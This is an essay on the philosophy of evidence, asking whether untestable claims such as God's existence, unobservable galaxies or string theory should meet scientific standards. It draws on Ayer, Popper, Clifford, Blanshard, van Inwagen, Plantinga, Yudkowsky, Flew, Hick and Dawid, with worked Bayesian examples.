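# Should untestable claims be held to the same standards of evidence as scientific claims?

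## What makes a claim untestable, and what is a standard of evidence?

A claim is untestable if no available observation could support it or count against it. Such an observation may be impossible in principle, impossible in practice, or possible only when it is too late to matter. Common examples are the claims that God exists and that other universes exist. People still hold such beliefs firmly, and philosophers have long argued over whether these beliefs should meet the same standards of evidence as scientific ones.

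In *Language, Truth and Logic*, the British philosopher A. J. Ayer imagines experts investigating whether Goya painted a certain picture. They compare it with his accepted works, look for signs of forgery and search the records of the period for any mention of it. They may still disagree afterward, but each knows what evidence would confirm or discredit his opinion. Ayer then supposes that the same experts have studied philosophy, and that some maintain the picture is a set of ideas in God's mind while others maintain it is objectively real. Nothing on the canvas or in the archives bears on that disagreement. Should someone who believes the picture exists in God's mind have to meet the same standard of evidence as someone who believes Goya painted it? The answer depends on why nobody can test the claim, and on what "the same standard" means.

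### Four kinds of untestable claim

For some claims, no possible observation is relevant. Ayer's example, taken at random from the philosopher F. H. Bradley, was the claim that the Absolute (roughly, reality as a single whole) "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could not conceive of an observation that would settle whether this was true. The dispute about God's mind and the picture is of the same kind.

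Other claims cannot be tested directly but follow from a theory that can be. Cosmologists think that there are galaxies so far away that their light will never reach Earth. The theory that implies these galaxies exist also has consequences for the galaxies we can see, and astronomers have checked many of those consequences. Whether a claim can be tested directly depends partly on when someone tries to test it. Cosmologists usually forecast that in about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have carried every galaxy outside our local group out of sight. Astronomers living then could not check that billions of other galaxies exist, although the claim would still be true.

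Some claims can be tested only later, or only by living through the event. When Ayer wrote, no rocket could take him to the far side of the Moon to look for mountains, but he called the claim that they existed verifiable in principle because he knew what he would look for if he got there. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American physicist Alvin Weinberg considered harder cases, such as the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate it by drawing a tree of possible accidents, each branch starting with the failure of a part whose reliability they know from tests. The estimate is about one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures, partly because nobody can prove that the tree includes every way for a reactor to fail. Checking the estimate directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for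 10,000 years, and even then it implies only about one accident. People living beside a particular reactor can decisively confirm the claim that it will fail catastrophically only if the accident happens.

Weinberg called questions like this "trans-scientific", meaning questions of fact that people can state in the language of science but that science cannot answer. A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that he had mixed questions that science inherently cannot answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The objection seems right, though the reactor question doesn't fit either description well, because science could answer it with enough time and money, but nobody is going to spend them.

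In the remaining kind, people disagree about what would count as a test. In 1919 the young Karl Popper, later a leading philosopher of science, was helping in the Vienna clinics of the psychologist Alfred Adler, who traced much of behaviour to feelings of inferiority. In the lecture *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled telling Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit this theory. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. In the lecture, Popper also imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Freud could attribute the first man's act to repression and the second's to sublimation. A follower of Adler could say that both men felt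 inferior and needed to prove their daring, one by committing a crime and the other by attempting a rescue.

Popper concluded that no conceivable behaviour could contradict either theory, which would put them in the same category as claims about the Absolute. A footnote to the same lecture points to a milder diagnosis. Popper wrote that real support for a theory requires people to agree beforehand which observations would refute it, and he asked whether analysts had ever discussed such criteria. If the only problem was that they hadn't, the theories could become testable once analysts agreed on criteria, which is sometimes possible. A testable theory can also become untestable when people stop accepting what would refute it. On Popper's account, early Marxists made testable predictions about the coming revolution, and after these failed, later Marxists reinterpreted both the theory and the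 evidence until the two matched.

### Falsifiability and verificationism

Popper's contrasting case was Einstein, whose theory of gravitation implied that the Sun bends starlight, so that stars near the Sun's edge should appear slightly shifted away from it. The photographs that Arthur Eddington's expedition took during the eclipse of 1919 could have shown no shift, which would have counted heavily against the theory. Popper made this exposure to failure the mark of a scientific theory. A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. He meant this criterion to separate science from non-science, not to decide when a theory is true or acceptable, though readers often take it as advice about what to believe. He knew that science often errs and that pseudo-science may happen to be right. One of his examples is Galileo, who rejected the idea that the Moon causes the tides, on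 Popper's reading because it resembled astrology. Popper also thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, but he denied that their theories had the backing of empirical evidence in the scientific sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also accepted that a single conflicting observation is never enough in practice to reject a theory, since the measurement itself may be wrong.

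Ayer made a much stronger claim. He belonged to the logical positivists, a movement of the 1920s and 1930s that took science as the model of knowledge, and he defended verificationism, the view that a sentence is a factual claim about the world only if some possible observation would be relevant to whether it is true. He held that a sentence that fails this test is nonsense, neither true nor false, unless it is true or false by definition. His test allows statements about mountains on the Moon but rules out statements about the Absolute. If Ayer was right, nobody needs to ask how much evidence belief in the Absolute requires, because statements about it make no claim that anyone could believe.

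Philosophers had trouble saying exactly what "relevant" means. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame course notes, reviews their attempts. Requiring conclusive proof is too strict, because no finite number of observations proves that all men are mortal, and the laws of science would turn out to be nonsense. Requiring conclusive disproof also fails, because no finite number of observations disproves that there is a red swan somewhere. So Ayer proposed that a sentence is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it yields an observation that those premises do not yield alone. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin saw that this excludes nothing. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" passes the test because, together with the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is red", it yields "this is red", which the premise does not yield alone.

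In his second edition, of 1946, Ayer restricted the premises to those with a suitable link to observation. The logician Alonzo Church then showed that any sentence s could still count as meaningful. He took three unrelated observation sentences, p, q and r, and built this premise: either p is false and q is true, or r is true and s is false. Adding p to the premise yields r, so the premise is permitted. Adding s instead yields q, so s counts as meaningful. (If the premise already yields q by itself, s qualifies by another route.) The criterion itself also does not seem to be something anyone could check by observation. Most philosophers gave it up, and so in effect did Ayer. According to Discover's *The Limits of Science—and Scientists*, when someone asked him in the 1970s for the main weakness of logical positivism, he answered that "nearly all of it was false". Justus, however, argues in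 *Verificationism* that philosophers can still amend Ayer's criterion.

### Four meanings of "the same standard"

If untestable claims can be true or false, people can ask how confident to be in them, and by what standard. The word "standard" can mean at least four things.

In one sense, a standard of evidence is a rule that people should be as confident as the evidence warrants, and no more. John Locke defended this rule in 1690. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), he thought that in matters of the greatest concern we "transgress against our own light" when we believe without sufficient evidence or more firmly than the evidence allows. In the nineteenth century, W. K. Clifford demanded sufficient evidence for every belief, and William James argued for exceptions. The rule does not require laboratory tests, so a person can follow it when weighing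 a rumour or a scripture.

A second possible meaning is that claims need a particular kind of evidence, above all experiments that other people can repeat. This standard is far more demanding, and much ordinary knowledge fails it. Historians, for example, cannot rerun the fall of Rome. Ayer himself held that statements about the past never become more than highly probable, however strong the evidence. Anyone who insists on experiments in theology has to insist on them in history too, or explain why the two subjects should be treated differently.

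"Standard" can also mean a threshold, the level of confidence people require before they believe, assert or act on a claim. Particle physicists customarily announce a discovery at five sigma, which means roughly that if there were no new particle, chance alone would produce a signal at least that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. Researchers in many other fields accept one in twenty, so science has no single threshold to apply to other claims. The choice of threshold also affects what researchers can test. Weinberg considered a radiation dose of 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators of the time accepted. Extrapolating from high doses, this should raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. Testing that directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence and 195 million at 60 per cent, and even the smaller number is impractical.

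Finally, people may use "standard of evidence" to mean a procedure, such as peer review. Weinberg thought such procedures suited only questions that science can settle. For other questions, he preferred hearings in which opposing sides argue their case and cross-examine each other, as they did before American reactor-licensing boards. In the debate over supersonic airliners, he thought scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes more skin cancer, while a hearing might help with the effect of engine exhaust on the ozone layer, where the evidence was thinner. He left the decision whether to build the aircraft to politics. Using hearings does not relax Locke's rule, because board members can listen to both sides and still believe no more than the evidence supports.

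Much of the dispute about untestable claims depends on whether people use "standards of evidence" to mean scientific methods or a rule about how confident to be. A believer who says that faith need not meet scientific standards may mean only that nobody can run an experiment on God, and most sceptics would agree. A sceptic who says that faith must meet them may mean only that people should not be more confident than the evidence justifies, which many believers would accept. The two do disagree if the believer rejects that rule about confidence, or if they differ on how much evidence is enough.

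### Credence, priors and Bayes' rule

Probability gives a precise version of the rule. A person's credence in a claim is how confident he is in it, as a number from 0 to 1. His prior is the credence he has before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence: it is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, connects them:

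odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds for the picture can be worked out with invented figures. If one in every 100 pictures that owners hopefully attribute to Goya is his, the prior odds are 1 to 99. An expert then finds that the picture has a kind of canvas that turns up in 80 per cent of genuine Goyas and 4 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying the prior odds by 20 gives new odds of 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent. Counting pictures gives the same result. Of 10,000 such pictures, 80 of the 100 genuine ones and 396 of the 9,900 others have the canvas, so 80 of the 476 pictures with that canvas are Goyas.

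The word "likelihood" can mislead here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, the likelihood of a hypothesis is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. In this example, the likelihood is 80 per cent, but the probability that Goya painted the picture is 17 per cent.

A second, independent clue of the same strength would bring the odds to 400 to 99, or about 80 per cent. Someone who had started at even odds would then be above 99 per cent. The gap between the two people would have shrunk from 49 percentage points to about 20, and more evidence of this quality would shrink it further.

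If the claim is instead that the picture is a set of ideas in God's mind, every brushstroke and every document is exactly as probable whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Someone who starts out 1 per cent confident in the claim stays at 1 per cent, and someone who starts at 90 per cent stays at 90, however long they examine the picture together. Their credence in a claim of this sort depends entirely on their priors. But a ratio of 1 doesn't lower anyone's credence either, and the claim's denial is just as untestable, so the fact that nobody can test a claim is not in itself evidence that it is false.

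Adler's thousand cases gave his theory little or no support if it fitted the drowner, the rescuer and anything else they might have done equally well. Each case then had a ratio of about 1, and multiplying a thousand ones together still gives 1. (Popper would not have put it this way, since he denied that science works by accumulating support for theories.) By contrast, tests of valves and control rods do shift the odds of a reactor accident somewhat, and an observation that raises a cosmologist's credence in a theory also raises her credence in the distant galaxies it implies, even though she will never see them.

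## Why hold every claim to the same standard?

*The Ethics of Belief* (1877), an essay by the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford, makes the best-known case for a single standard. It begins with a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship was not well built and has often needed repairs, and he wonders whether to pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of it by reasoning that the ship has survived many storms, that Providence will surely protect so many families, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

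Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths, however sincere he was, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship arrives safely and makes many more voyages. He thinks the owner is just as guilty, though nobody has found him out. Whether the ship sank was a matter of luck, but in both versions the owner formed his belief by stifling his doubts.

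Clifford blames the owner for his belief as well as for failing to have the ship inspected. One could object that only the failure was wrong, since the owner could have believed in his ship and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that the owner had a duty to inspect her however sure he felt. But he thinks that someone who is already convinced, or who wants to be, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in doubt.

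Clifford uses three more premises to extend his judgment of the shipowner to everyone. The first is that belief guides action. A belief that changes nothing today is stored up and affects which other beliefs a person later accepts. The second is that no belief is private, because people inherit the words and ideas they think with and pass them on. Even a villager talking in the alehouse helps to spread superstitions or end them. The third is that believing without enough evidence weakens the habit of testing things, though a single such belief may do no damage. Clifford compares this to theft, which makes the thief dishonest even if the owner never misses the money. Credulous people also encourage their neighbours to lie to them. Clifford concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He makes no exception for a man who is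 too busy to study the evidence, saying that such a man should have no time to believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument in two premises. People have an epistemic duty (a duty they have as seekers of knowledge) to possess sufficient evidence for their beliefs, and they have a moral duty to fulfil their epistemic duties. Clifford's remarks about action, society and habit are meant to support the moral premise. The one about habit seems the weakest, because it is a psychological claim for which he offers no evidence, and plenty of people seem to believe horoscopes carelessly but still take care when judging whether a bridge is safe. Someone who doubts that it is always morally wrong to believe without sufficient evidence can still accept the epistemic duty.

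A bigger gap in the ship example is that the shipowner could have hired a surveyor to check his belief, whereas nobody can check claims about the Absolute. A religious believer could therefore accept everything Clifford says about the ship and consider it irrelevant to God. The other two parts of Clifford's essay deal with claims that people cannot check.

### When belief may go beyond experience

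In the second part, on testimony, Clifford thinks we may believe a witness if we have reason to think he is honest and in a position to know. We can believe a chemist who says that certain substances combine to make another, because other chemists can and do check the result. If the same chemist says that an oxygen atom has kept exactly the same weight throughout all time, we have no right to believe him, because limited and approximate experiments could never show it. Clifford also imagines a celestial visitor who tells him things he did not know, all of which turn out to be true. He would trust the visitor on matters that people can check, but not about heaven, because nothing shows that the visitor knows anything about it.

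Clifford's standard seems too strict. A visitor who is always right about hard questions is more likely to have some unusual source of knowledge, which should make us at least a little more confident in the rest of what he says. Clifford allows only "interesting conjecture" here because he treats belief as something a person either has or lacks.

The third part, which readers often leave out, is more permissive. A burnt child who avoids today's fire assumes that it will behave like yesterday's, so every belief that guides action goes beyond experience. On how far it may go, Clifford answers that we may assume that what we do not know is like what we do know. His example is hydrogen in the Sun. A spectroscope spreads light out so that particular lines become visible, and the lines that hydrogen produces in experiments on Earth also appear in sunlight. Nobody can fetch a sample from the Sun,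 but the instrument registers the same thing in both cases, the rate at which the light vibrates. If it were an unreliable guide to what the Sun contains, chemists should not trust it for testing metals either. The belief about the Sun is tied to beliefs that anyone can check, much as the belief in galaxies beyond our sight is tied to observations of nearer ones.

Clifford treats history the same way. He accepts that the Athenians besieged Syracuse because we have manuscripts of Thucydides, other manuscripts describe him as living at the time, and people rarely forge whole histories without a motive. He permits such inferences, though he considers them less secure than those of physics because we know the regularities of human character less fully and exactly than those of nature. Hall, in *The Clifford/James Debate*, notes that Clifford also thought it could be a duty to act on a probability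 too weak to justify belief. Hall's example is a weather forecast, which sailors and pilots have to use although it is only probable.

Two of Clifford's limits are harder to defend. He says that no evidence could justify believing in an event that breaks the uniformity of nature, and that we may form only hypotheses about what humans cannot verify, to help us ask better questions. By Bayes' rule, even a claim with prior odds of one to a million reaches even odds if the evidence is a million times more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Evidence that strong may never turn up for a miracle, but Clifford makes the stronger claim that no evidence could be enough.

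### Blanshard's rule

The American philosopher Brand Blanshard stated a version that avoids this problem. In his Gifford Lectures, a long-running series on religion at the Scottish universities, he reduced the ethics of belief to one rule, "Equate your assent to the evidence." Assent can be weak or strong, so the rule permits weak assent to poorly supported claims. It also forbids believing less than the evidence supports. Blanshard criticised psychologists who had decided, before looking, that the evidence for psychical research could prove nothing. He could think of no exceptions to his rule. He allowed that other duties may interrupt the search for truth, and that a detective may have to lie to catch a criminal, but he thought nobody may deceive himself.

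Blanshard held that the same rule of evidence applies inside and outside religion, because thinking aims at truth whatever the subject. He complained that Western religion had often reversed this rule. The churches cared little what people believed about holy water, whose effects could be partly tested, but demanded unquestioning assent to doctrines so deep that Aquinas and Leibniz struggled with them.

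Blanshard's hardest case is Tomás de Torquemada, the inquisitor-general of Spain, who he says sent some two thousand people to the stake. Torquemada thought that heresy led to eternal torment, and that an hour of fire might make a heretic repent in time. If he was right, burning people could be a kindness. He was probably sincere, and he acted from a sense of duty. Blanshard concluded that Torquemada's wrong lay in being certain of something he had no right to be sure of. This case extends the argument to untestable claims, because Torquemada had no way to check his belief, whereas the shipowner could have hired a surveyor.

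Blanshard admitted that his rule reduces religious certainties to probabilities at best, and he quoted the philosopher Dorothy Emmet asking who had ever worshipped a tenable hypothesis. He replied that people do brave things on hypotheses, as Columbus did when he crossed the Atlantic. He was also more lenient than Clifford toward busy people, allowing them to rely on authorities in religion as they do in science if they choose them carefully.

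### The missing boundary

A standard that let people be confident in untestable claims without evidence would allow confidence in claims that contradict each other. Clifford illustrates part of this problem with two religions. On his account, Muhammad taught that there is one God and that everyone faces either eternal happiness or eternal suffering, while the Buddha taught that there is no God and that those who are good enough are eventually annihilated. The followers of each can cite their founder's goodness and the comfort his teaching brings. If neither doctrine needs evidence because nobody can test it, people could be confident in either one, even though they cannot both be true.

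Suppose there are ten doctrines, each incompatible with the rest, and nothing favours any of them. One person's credences in all ten cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so someone who treats them alike can give each at most 10 per cent. Under the looser rule, ten people could each be 90 per cent confident in a different doctrine, and at least nine of them would be wrong. Permitting incompatible beliefs is not itself a contradiction, but the looser rule gives none of the ten any reason to think that he is the one who is right.

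The looser rule would also reward people for making their claims untestable. A surveyor can check the shipowner's belief that his hull is sound. Suppose the shipowner instead comes to believe that Providence protects the ship in a way no surveyor can detect, and sometimes withdraws its protection for reasons of its own. Under the looser rule he would now be entitled to his confidence, though he has learned nothing about the ship. According to Popper, the later Marxists made this kind of change to their theory. Blanshard recalled asking an able Catholic scientist what he would do if an authoritative papal pronouncement contradicted a fact he knew as a scientist. The scientist answered that he would know in advance that either the fact was not a fact or he had misunderstood the pronouncement.

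An untestable claim can also become testable. Nobody could see the far side of the Moon until 1959, so a looser rule for untestable claims would have allowed someone to be certain that there were cities there until the first photographs arrived. These arguments count against a looser rule for untestable claims in general. William James wanted an exception for only a few special choices, and the arguments leave open whether he could justify it. They also count against a stricter rule that rejects every untestable claim, since the denials of those claims are untestable too.

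### Does the principle pass its own test?

Critics have often asked what evidence supports Clifford's principle. No experiment shows that it is wrong to believe things on insufficient evidence. If the principle itself lacks sufficient evidence, then by its own terms it is wrong to believe it. Ayer's criterion of meaning faced much the same problem.

The usual reply is that evidence need not come from experiments. Most people who hear the shipowner story judge him guilty even when the ship arrives, and that judgment is a kind of evidence. Clifford also thought that people could examine moral rules and improve them. He wrote that Europeans had long believed it kind to give money to any beggar who asked, until some looked into the effects and changed their minds.

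Clifford supports his principle with a couple of stories and some remarks about habit. These may be enough to support a rule that is sound in most cases, but they don't obviously support one that holds "always, everywhere, and for anyone". Clifford refused to believe his chemist about the oxygen atom because limited experience cannot establish an exact and universal claim, yet his own principle is also universal and rests on limited evidence. The critics seem to be right on this point.

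Zamulinski, in *The Cliffordian Virtue*, defends the more modest claim that it is a virtue to be disposed to *try* to live by Clifford's ethics of belief. He offers new deductive arguments for this and puts more weight on striving than on success. Blanshard's rule is also easier to defend, because a person can apply it to itself. He should be as confident in the rule as the arguments for it warrant, so if they warrant 90 per cent confidence, he can be 90 per cent confident without breaking it, though Blanshard himself sounded surer than that. The objection also doesn't establish the opposing view, because even if nobody can show that beliefs always need evidence, it does not follow that some beliefs don't.

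### Is religion singled out?

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, accuses Clifford's followers of a double standard. He believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, but David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, understood every argument he could offer for this and still disagreed. If the evidence is good enough, why didn't it convince Lewis? In politics, well-informed and intelligent people have argued for decades about whether capital punishment deters murderers, and few of them respond to the disagreement by giving up their opinions. Scientists also keep their opinions when other experts disagree. Van Inwagen cites two leading experts on the Neanderthals who fitted the same fossils into very different accounts of human evolution.

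Van Inwagen says that hardly anyone quotes Clifford against a political theory or a theory of free will. He infers that many critics of religion tacitly accept what he calls the Difference Thesis, which holds that religious beliefs either should meet a stricter standard than other beliefs or typically do worse by the same standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Religion* gives the second half some support, saying that most people's religious beliefs do not seem to meet the evidentialist standard. Van Inwagen argues that most people's political beliefs would not meet it either.

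Van Inwagen then offers the critics a choice. They can restrict evidence to what people can show each other, such as photographs, instrument readings and published arguments, but such evidence has not brought philosophers or voters to agree. Or they can also count private insights that people are unable to communicate. His own best guess is that he can be justified in disagreeing with Lewis because he has such an insight. But then the critics cannot rule out that some religious believers have one too.

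Van Inwagen says that none of this refutes Clifford's principle. A follower of Clifford can accept the charge and become less confident about free will and capital punishment. That is unwelcome but not absurd, and someone who is 60 per cent sure that a policy will work can still vote for it. He answers a similar suggestion about scientists by pointing out that they really do believe their disputed theories. One physicist told him flatly that superstring theory would come to nothing, while other leading physicists expected it to guide their field for a century. But this doesn't show that physicists should be so confident.

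Private insight does not help as much as van Inwagen hopes. Lewis could claim an insight too, and neither man could show that his was the real one. In everyday life we judge rival claims to insight by track record, and a doctor who keeps making correct diagnoses earns trust even if she can't explain how she does it. Claims about free will or God have no comparable record. As for the history, Popper's complaint about Adler's thousand cases was surely that Adler's confidence exceeded his evidence, although Popper did not cite Clifford. But van Inwagen seems right that people who invoke Clifford's standard seldom apply it first to their own politics.

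### Does science rest on beliefs that nobody can prove?

Arthur Balfour, a future British prime minister, made a deeper version of the complaint in *The Foundations of Belief* (1895). Scientists learn about the world through observation, which they also describe as the last step in a chain of causes running from the object through light and nerves to the brain. The observer is aware only of that last step, so he has to trust the chain to conclude that the world is as it appears. Any observation he makes to check the chain also relies on it. The belief that nature is uniform has a similar problem, since past regularities are evidence about the future only if nature is uniform. Balfour thought that people who accept such beliefs without proof are not entitled to reject theology for lacking proof.

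The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed a related argument in *Reason and Belief in God* (1983). He calls a belief basic if a person holds it without basing it on other beliefs. For instance, I remember having breakfast, and I don't infer this from anything. Many philosophers had held that a belief is properly basic only if it is self-evident, evident to the senses, or a report about one's own mind that could not be mistaken. Plantinga pointed out that this criterion does not meet its own conditions, and he doubted that anyone had derived it from beliefs that do. He concluded that belief in God may be properly basic too, perhaps arising directly when someone looks at the night sky.

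Plantinga anticipated being asked whether belief in the Great Pumpkin could then be basic as well. (In the comic strip *Peanuts*, a boy called Linus expects the Great Pumpkin to appear every Halloween.) He answered that someone can reject a bad criterion without accepting every belief it excluded, and that people should work out a better one from clear examples. He added that Christians need not use the same examples as atheists. But believers in any other doctrine can choose their own examples too, so his answer still doesn't settle which beliefs can be basic.

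Balfour and Plantinga are right that nobody can supply evidence for everything, because reasons have to start somewhere. Clifford half admits this when he says we have no right to believe that nature is absolutely uniform, only to assume it is uniform enough for our purposes. But memory, perception and induction are not optional in the way theology is. A theologian relies on all three when he reads a text or expects his argument to look as good tomorrow as it does today. This doesn't prove that they are reliable, but believers and sceptics already share them, so someone who adds another unproved belief has to explain why he chose it over its rivals. Plantinga accepted that evidence can overturn a basic belief, so although he and a sceptic start with very different credences, both should revise them when evidence arrives.

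So the defensible version of "the same standard" is Locke's rule that people should be as confident as their evidence warrants. The rule does not demand experiments, a demand that would rule out belief in Clifford's example of the siege of Syracuse as well as belief in God. It also does not set a single threshold for belief; as Hall notes, Clifford never said how much evidence is sufficient. Van Inwagen and Balfour accuse people who claim to follow the rule of applying it to religion while exempting politics or science, but that accusation has force only if the rule should apply to all of these subjects.

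## Can there be evidence for what no experiment can reach?

Reasoning like Clifford's about hydrogen in the Sun can also support claims about places that no instrument will ever reach. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a spaceship that sets out at nearly the speed of light for a distant cluster of galaxies. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so by the time the colonists arrive, no message from them can ever reach Earth. Someone deciding whether to help pay for the colony, purely for the good of the people who will live there, still needs to know whether the ship keeps existing or vanishes on the way.

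Yudkowsky thinks the ship goes on existing. Physicists have tested the laws of nature many times, and those laws imply that matter and energy do not vanish. Anyone who thinks the ship disappears has to add a law saying that things cease to exist once they can no longer affect us. Yudkowsky describes belief in the ship as belief in the "implied invisible" and contrasts it with belief in the "additional invisible", such as the belief that a Flying Spaghetti Monster eats a particle of light once the particle is out of reach.

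The extra law lowers the theory's prior probability because it makes the theory longer. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down is one of 2^100 possible messages of that length, and the available probability is divided among them. On this way of counting, a law that takes another 20 bits to state makes the whole theory about a million times less probable at the outset. Billions of extra galaxies don't lower the prior, because the same equations already describe them.

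The ordinary laws fit every observation that anyone here will ever make equally well with or without a vanishing rule. The likelihood ratio between the two versions is therefore 1, so tests on Earth favour neither, and the preference for the ordinary laws comes entirely from the prior. But people rely on the same preference for simpler laws everywhere else. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, compares Einstein's theory of gravity with a version in which gravity becomes repulsive in 2100. Both are falsifiable and fit all the evidence so far equally well, yet no sensible physicist gives them the same credence. Someone who refuses to prefer the simpler law for the spaceship has no good reason to expect gravity to stay attractive in 2100.

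Tested laws can also count against a claim that nobody can check. *The Fabric of Real Things*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the example of a claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. We will never be able to check this directly, but what we know about the Sun makes it extremely improbable.

### A teapot, a dragon and a gardener

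In a 1952 essay, Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to see. Nobody could disprove the claim, but Russell thought it would be nonsense to conclude that nobody had the right to doubt it. He added that if ancient books said the teapot existed and schools taught this every Sunday, people would treat doubters as eccentrics.

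The teapot claim is definite, and a large enough search could test it. It is implausible because no tested theory implies it and what we know about teapots counts against it. They are made on Earth, and nobody is known to have launched one. Plantinga has used this point against the comparison with God. He argued that a mere lack of evidence would justify agnosticism. His example was that nobody has evidence that the number of stars is even, but nobody concludes that it is odd. He seems right that we give the teapot low credence because of background knowledge and not just because of the lack of a test. A theist still has to say what credence God's existence should start with, and the stars example suggests 50 per cent only because there are two equally natural possibilities.

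The astronomer Carl Sagan described a man who says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors see nothing, he says the dragon is invisible. When they suggest spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, he says it floats. When they suggest a heat sensor, he says its fire is heatless. In Yudkowsky's retelling in *Belief in Belief*, the later excuses make the claim untestable, since visitors might still have heard an invisible dragon breathing or seen its footprints appear. Yudkowsky also notes that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, which suggests that at some level he expects the garage to be empty.

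The British philosopher Antony Flew made a similar point about religion in 1950, adapting a story by John Wisdom. Two explorers find a clearing in the jungle where flowers grow among weeds, and one says a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so they put up an electric fence and patrol it with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the wire and the dogs never bark. The believer says the gardener is invisible, has no scent and cannot feel shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one. Flew thought that believers qualify the claim that God loves us in the same way when a child dies of cancer, and he asked them what would have to happen to show that God does not love us or does not exist.

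The believer's claim still has content, contrary to Flew's complaint, because an undetectable gardener could exist. The believer's mistake is easier to see if we put numbers on his confidence. Suppose he starts out 50 per cent confident that there is no gardener, 49 per cent confident that there is an ordinary one and 1 per cent confident that there is one whom no fence or dog could detect. If the tests rule out the ordinary gardener, the odds against there being any gardener are 50 to 1, and his confidence that there is one should fall to about 2 per cent. The believer in the story instead transfers his confidence in the ordinary gardener to the undetectable one.

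### Could religious claims be tested after death?

The English philosopher John Hick replied in 1960 that Christianity does make a claim about what will happen. He described two men walking the same road, one who thinks it leads to a Celestial City and one who thinks it leads nowhere. Nothing on the way settles the matter, but if there is a city, both will find out when they turn the last corner. Hick called this "eschatological verification", or verification at the end of things. It could confirm the believer's claim but not refute it, because if there is no life after death, nobody will be able to find that out after dying.

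Hick was answering philosophers who held that "God exists" only looks like a factual statement. According to Wernham's *Eschatological Verification and Parontological Obfuscation* (1967), Hick's argument rests on the predictions that there will some day be a life of complete fulfilment and happiness, and that Jesus will reign in it. If people could in principle verify these predictions, and "God exists" entails them, then "God exists" is a factual statement too.

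The philosopher Kai Nielsen objected that Hick's argument was circular. Hick had written of the "divine purpose" and of Christ, and anyone who doubts that statements about God are factual will also doubt that predictions mentioning God are factual. Wernham grants that this is a fair criticism of Hick's wording, but notes that the two predictions above do not mention God. George Mavrodes said that Hick's whole method was circular, because nobody can tell what would verify a sentence without already knowing what it means. Wernham replies that Hick took the meaning for granted and asked only whether the sentence is an assertion rather than, say, a command.

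Taking God out of the predictions creates a different problem. A happy afterlife in which Jesus reigns would be strong evidence for the Christian God, but not proof, since such a place could conceivably exist without an all-powerful creator. Hick's argument also gives nobody evidence in this life. It may answer Ayer, who thought that statements about God are meaningless, but it does not answer Clifford, who would ask what entitles the believer to be confident now.

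### String theory and its missing rivals

Physicists disagree in much the same way about theories they cannot test. According to string theory, tiny strings and membranes underlie all of physics, in a space with extra dimensions too small to detect. Physicists hope it will unite gravity with the other forces. Its characteristic effects should appear only at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator people can build today, yet many physicists have trusted it for decades.

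In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, Dawid (2017) gives three arguments for trusting an untested theory. The no-alternatives argument is that scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and found none. The meta-inductive argument is that similar theories in the same field have tended to succeed when tested. The argument from unexpected explanations is that the theory also solves problems it was not designed to solve. String theorists cite string theory's account of black hole entropy as an example.

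Dawid calls this "non-empirical confirmation", because string theory makes no prediction about whether anyone will find a rival to it. He excludes elegance and gut feeling, which nobody can measure reliably and no observation of the world ties to success. He uses "confirmation" to mean only that a theory becomes more probable. He says such arguments have never conclusively established a theory in any field, and he does not expect them to.

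In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) prove that failing to find a rival to a theory can raise the probability that the theory is "empirically adequate". This means that it is consistent with all past and future observations, which is a weaker claim than that it is true. The failure cannot directly support the theory's adequacy, so they connect the two through the unknown number of rival theories that would fit the existing data and meet the same theoretical requirements. If there are few such rivals, scientists are more likely to fail to find one, and their existing theory is more likely to be adequate.

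The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. Once we know how many rivals exist, the failure to find one tells us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The number of rivals is independent of how hard the problem is for scientists.
3. More rivals never make failure more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
4. More rivals never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
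5. For at least two numbers of rivals that are both possible, the smaller makes both failure and adequacy strictly more likely.

A person must also not be certain that there are infinitely many rivals. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without the second assumption.

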